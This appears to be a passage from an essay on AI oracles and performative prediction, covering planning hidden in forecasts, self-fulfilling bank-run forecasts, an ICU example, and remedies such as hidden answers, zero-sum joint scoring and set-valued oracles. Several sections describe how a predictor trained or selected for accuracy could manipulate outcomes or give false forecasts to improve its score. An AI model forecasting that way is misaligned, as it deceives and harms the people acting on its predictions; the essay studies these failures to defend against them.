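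Descriptive questions can get around this too. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a binary search over plans. The asker divides the plans in half, asks what will happen if the choice comes from each half, keeps the half with the better predicted outcome, and divides it again. After 50 rounds and only 100 forecasts, one plan is left.

The work remains, though, because the outcome of choosing from the first half depends on which plan the remaining 49 rounds will pick out. To answer even the first question correctly, the oracle has to determine how good a plan the asker will eventually find there. A formula may give the answer, but if the oracle has to search, its search serves the asker. Modelled planning normally serves the goals of rivals, customers or ministries. Here the oracle has to predict the asker's own planning, so there is little difference between modelling a planner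 and planning for the asker.

### What the asker does next

A milder version of the same problem affects any question about an action that other actions will follow. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a card game. The player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever the player does afterwards. Any other sequence loses.

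If I start with a diamond, how often I win depends on how I choose my other two cards. If I choose them at random, I win a quarter of the time, so I should have started with a heart. If I make the best choices, I always win. If I get each later card right with probability x, I win with probability x², so a diamond is the better start only if x is above about 0.71.

An oracle that answers "one quarter" is forecasting what I will actually do, while one that answers "always" has worked out what I ought to do and assumed that I will do it. The second answer is partly a recommendation, and it could mislead a player who will choose at random. A descriptive oracle should therefore base its answer on the choices the asker will actually make later.

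This separates the two kinds of question only for askers who plan badly. If I am good at the game, my actual later choices are the best ones. They are also the best ones if I intend to ask the oracle again before each card, because then it has to predict what I will do with its own future answers.

The asker can avoid some of this by saying what comes next. "What happens if I cut to 5?" doesn't specify whether the firm will move again after the rival has gone to 4.25. If the firm then switched to its own best response, about 4.06, it would earn 33.0 until the rival reacted, instead of the 31.25 it would earn by staying at 5. "What happens if I cut to 5 and stay there for a year?" has one answer, and the oracle can find it without planning for the firm. The firm then has to decide for itself whether staying at 5 is wise.

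### Asking what an expert would do

People can also skip the list of options and ask, "What would an expert do here?" This is a question about someone's behaviour, and the answer is a plan. A program that predicts a grandmaster's moves can play chess by making the moves it predicts.

Douglas and colleagues give two reasons why such a plan may be worse than the expert's, even if the predictor is as good as its data allow.

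A predictor trained on experts may answer "what happens when an expert does A" instead of "what happens if I do A". The answers can differ when the expert has information that the predictor lacks. For example, a trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise will buy or sell accordingly, and always make a profit. A predictor trained only on the trades and their results gives equal chances to the trader buying or selling now, and correctly predicts a profit if the trader buys. But the trader's decision to buy is a sign that the share will rise, and mine isn't. If I pick a trade at random using the predicted chances, I lose half the time.

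The other problem is that the predictor may predict ordinary play after a good first move. Suppose it has learned the card game from people who choose at random. A random player wins a quarter of the games that start with a diamond and half of those that start with a heart, so two thirds of winners started with a heart. The predictor therefore gives a probability of 2/3 that a winner's first card is a heart. Someone who follows its predictions throughout wins two thirds of the time, although a player could win every time.

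A larger model trained on the same data would make the same mistakes. Retraining the predictor on the games it has played and won helps. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, which the card game meets, this process converges on the best possible play.

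They also tried retraining small networks. One had been trained on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. When asked to win against an opponent who moved at random, it averaged 0.71 points a game going first, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. After two rounds of retraining, it averaged 0.83. Another network had been trained on examples of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting for five of the switches changed every time, and only the experts knew it. The network made predictions as if its own guesses had been correct. Retraining reduced a measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but the success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1% because the network still had no access to the code.

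There is a gap between predicting an expert and giving good advice, and developers can close much of it by training on results. Bengio and colleagues forbid such training because it rewards a system for reaching a goal, so developers who want a pure predictor must accept worse plans. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this might even be useful as a deliberate limit on what a powerful model can do. Commercial developers have mostly not kept to pure prediction, since the usual methods for turning a language model into an assistant involve training it further on its own outputs.

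### Forecasts that people hear

In all these cases, the oracle's answer affects the world only through the asker's decision. Many forecasts also reach the agents they predict, who can change their plans in response.

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts. Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives the biblical example of Jonah, who predicted that Nineveh would be destroyed, after which its people repented and the city survived. By the 1970s, philosophers of science had largely decided that such effects were minor or easy to avoid. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, argued that they had settled the matter too soon.

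Suppose everybody trusts an oracle, and someone asks it how likely a run on a certain bank is. If it announces 0.30, a few depositors get nervous and the probability of a run is 0.30. If it announces 0.99, nearly everyone rushes to withdraw and the probability is 0.99. Both predictions are self-consistent, but the expected squared error of a correct probability p is p × (1 − p), which is 0.21 for the first and 0.0099 for the second. An oracle that chose between them to minimize this error would announce 0.99 and make a run almost certain.

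Accuracy can also favour a forecast that isn't self-consistent. In an example from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it.

| Announced risk | Extra care? | Actual risk | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
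| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |

No forecast comes true in this case. A forecast of exactly 70% gets the best score, because it is the highest at which care is still withheld and most of the patients die. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that when forecasts influence outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster would believe after announcing it.

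### When training rewards the run

It doesn't follow that a predictor trained for accuracy will learn to cause bank runs. That depends on how the training works.

Gradient descent, as developers normally use it for prediction, treats the outcomes in the data as given. With squared error, each adjustment moves the forecast, on average, in proportion to

(actual frequency of runs) − (forecast).

At 0.30 the two are equal, so the forecast stays there, even though 0.99 would score better. The method never compares the scores of these two forecasts. Its final forecast depends on where it starts and on how people react to the forecasts in between, and it may well settle on the one with the worse score.

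The result is different if developers compare finished predictors by their accuracy after release. If they release 100 versions in 100 similar towns and keep the one with the smallest error, a version that announced 0.99 will win. Reinforcement learning on real outcomes creates the same pressure, and so do customers who buy the forecasts with the best record.

Hudson lists four ways the pressure could arise, one of which is competition of this kind. The predictor could also contain a search that picks answers by their expected score. The other two are that a predictor trained only on historical data behaves differently once people start acting on its predictions, and that developers build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent. Modelled planning matters for the search, since a predictor that already plans in order to model other agents may acquire such a search more easily.

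In an online post on the safety of oracles, Rubi and Johannes point out that historical data contain no examples of the oracle's own forecasts changing anything. An oracle that ignores its influence can therefore fit the data as well as one that would exploit it. Rubi and Johannes would like the first kind, but they don't know how to design training to make it more likely.

### Hiding the answer

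The oldest proposed remedy is an oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody heard its answer, for example if people saw only a blank screen. According to Rubi and Johannes, developers would train it by picking a small share of questions at random, keeping the answers secret until the outcome was known, and letting the oracle learn only from those questions. In the bank's case, the single correct answer is then the probability of a run if nobody hears the prediction.

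This is slow, because developers who hide 1% of the answers need, on average, a hundred questions for each training example. The hiding can also fail, because people who don't get an answer to an important question tend to ask it again in other words. If they then get an answer, the oracle learns from an outcome that its own prediction could have affected.

Whether the answer is useful depends on the question. The hospital would learn that 90% of these patients die if nobody intervenes, which is what it needs to know. But if a founder asks whether her company will succeed, investors will read the forecast and use it to decide how much money to put in. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the forecast assumes she never reads it, which is false once she has. It accurately describes only what would have happened if she hadn't read it.

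Using several oracles can also undo the protection. For example, two AI companies might each ask their own oracle about the price of computer chips. Each oracle predicts what would happen if its own forecast stayed hidden but people heard the other's. Each forecast therefore depends on the other, and the two settle only at a price that would still be correct once announced. This brings back self-fulfilling forecasts, and competing firms would be quite likely to end up in this situation. Rubi and Johannes think the solution is to ask about a world in which nobody can build an oracle. But they know of no way to train an oracle to do this, and for some questions such a world would be too unlike ours to be informative.

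### Scoring two predictors against each other

The hospital could avoid the paradox by asking what happens if it gives extra care and what happens if it doesn't. The answers, 20% and 90%, stay true after the hospital hears them, because the patients' outcomes depend on the care and not on the forecast. This is a point in favour of asking "what happens if I do A".

But it gives the oracle a new way to cheat. Suppose developers score the oracle on its forecast for whichever action the hospital takes. If it forecasts honestly, the hospital gives the care and the expected squared error is 0.16. If it falsely claims that 95% would die with the care, the hospital withholds the care, 90% die as forecast, and the expected error is only 0.09. The false claim doesn't hurt the oracle's score because nobody tests it. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with a single predictor, no scoring rule that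 treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

Hudson's remedy is to use two predictors and score each on its own accuracy minus the other's. For each action, the hospital uses the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one predictor dishonestly forecasts 95% and the other honestly forecasts 20%, the hospital gives the care, and the expected error is 0.72 for the dishonest forecast and 0.16 for the honest one. If a predictor falsely forecast that patients do well without care, the hospital would test that forecast and discover it was wrong. A predictor also gains nothing by steering the hospital towards an easily predicted outcome, because that improves both predictors' accuracy equally.

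The main proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities, which real predictors won't. The incentive to be honest is also weak for actions that nobody takes, so a hospital that wanted to know how bad the alternative was could still get a poor answer. A stricter rule is to take whichever action the predictors disagree about, but then small random errors would decide the treatment. In Hudson's experiments, which used a toy environment, training on the zero-sum score improved accuracy and the quality of decisions and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

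Joint scoring is also less effective when forecasts are public. Two predictors score zero whether they both announce 0.99 for the bank run or both announce 0.30, so they no longer gain from the run but have no incentive to avoid it. Changing the scoring rule for a single predictor also has limits. For yes-or-no questions where forecasts have a bounded influence, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one. No scoring rule can do this with three or more outcomes. And since 0.99 is already self-consistent, getting close to self-consistency would not by itself rule it out.

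### Treating the announcement as an action

Bengio and colleagues make no attempt to hide the oracle's influence. Their predictor has to answer questions such as "How likely is a run if the published forecast is set to 0.30?" In their notation, a forecast q is self-consistent if

q = Q(run | do(published forecast = q)).

The "do" means that the predictor must treat the number as set from outside. Otherwise it could make the same mistake as the person copying the share trader. A trusted oracle's announcement of 0.99 would ordinarily be evidence that the bank is in trouble, but here the number is hypothetical. The predictor may use it to forecast what depositors will do, but must not use it to judge the bank's finances.

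The predictor reports the consequences of each possible announcement, and the scaffold around it selects which one to publish. For the bank, either 0.30 or 0.99 would be accurate if published. The scaffold could apply a written rule that prefers the answer with less predicted harm, which is 0.30.

This seems the right choice, but it is output selection, done openly by a rule that people wrote. The selection can't be avoided if either number would be true if announced and the oracle must give one. For questions like this, "what will happen?" can't be fully separated from "what should happen?", however the predictor works internally.

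When no announcement is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing one that is as close to self-consistent as possible. This works badly in the hospital example, where announcing 70% misses the actual risk by 20 percentage points and every other number misses by more. A scaffold that followed only this rule would therefore announce 70%, which would lead the hospital to withhold the extra care. The guardrail would not block this forecast, because the patients would get no extra care without a forecast either. The hospital would do much better to ask about the care directly.

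### Reporting a range

Heitzig wants to remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities, determined by a fixed mathematical rule, instead of a single number. People who hear the set may act on any part of it, so he requires it to contain every probability that could result from their doing so, and no others. If several sets meet this condition, the rule takes the smallest.

In his example, an oracle predicts a founder's chance of success, and three predictions would be accurate if announced: 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance is 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would discourage people and lower the chance to 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it to 0.23, and so on down to 0.1. If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, and people never react to a range more extremely than they would to some number inside it, the oracle's answer is "between 0.1 and 0.4".

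The oracle has nothing to select, but the founder may not like its answer. An announcement of 0.9 would also have come true, but the rule excludes it because nobody starting from 0.4 would get there. A more even-handed rule includes every self-consistent number and gives her "between 0.1 and 0.9", which is too wide to be much use. If ambiguity itself unsettles people, and the oracle may report any set, the smallest answer is a range from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus scattered separate points above it. Somebody also has to decide which version of the rule to use, although they can do that once, before any questions come in.

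The rule also weakens the case that an oracle could do without internal planning. To apply the rule, the oracle has to estimate how people would respond to each range it might announce, but it will have data only on their responses to the range it does announce. Heitzig leaves open how it should learn about the others. Past records help least with these forecasts, because they concern how people would respond to something new.

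### Leaving minds out

The bluntest remedy is to build an AI that doesn't model minds in any detail. Its designers would allow only a limited class of simple models of people and other AI systems. Such an AI could still be very good with materials and machines, but it would be much less able to work out which words would make depositors panic or what its own programmers want to hear.

For strategic questions, this gives up most of what people wanted from the oracle. It might still be able to fit a trend to the rival's past prices, but it couldn't work out what a ministry would do about a new kind of tax. The designers would also have to make sure that it never built a detailed model of a person indirectly, such as while solving a problem that seemed unrelated to people.

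Even then, simple regularities could be enough to cause trouble. A predictor might learn only that runs tend to follow high forecasts, and nothing about depositors' fears or plans. If its developers kept whichever version had the best record, they could still end up with the one that announces 0.99.
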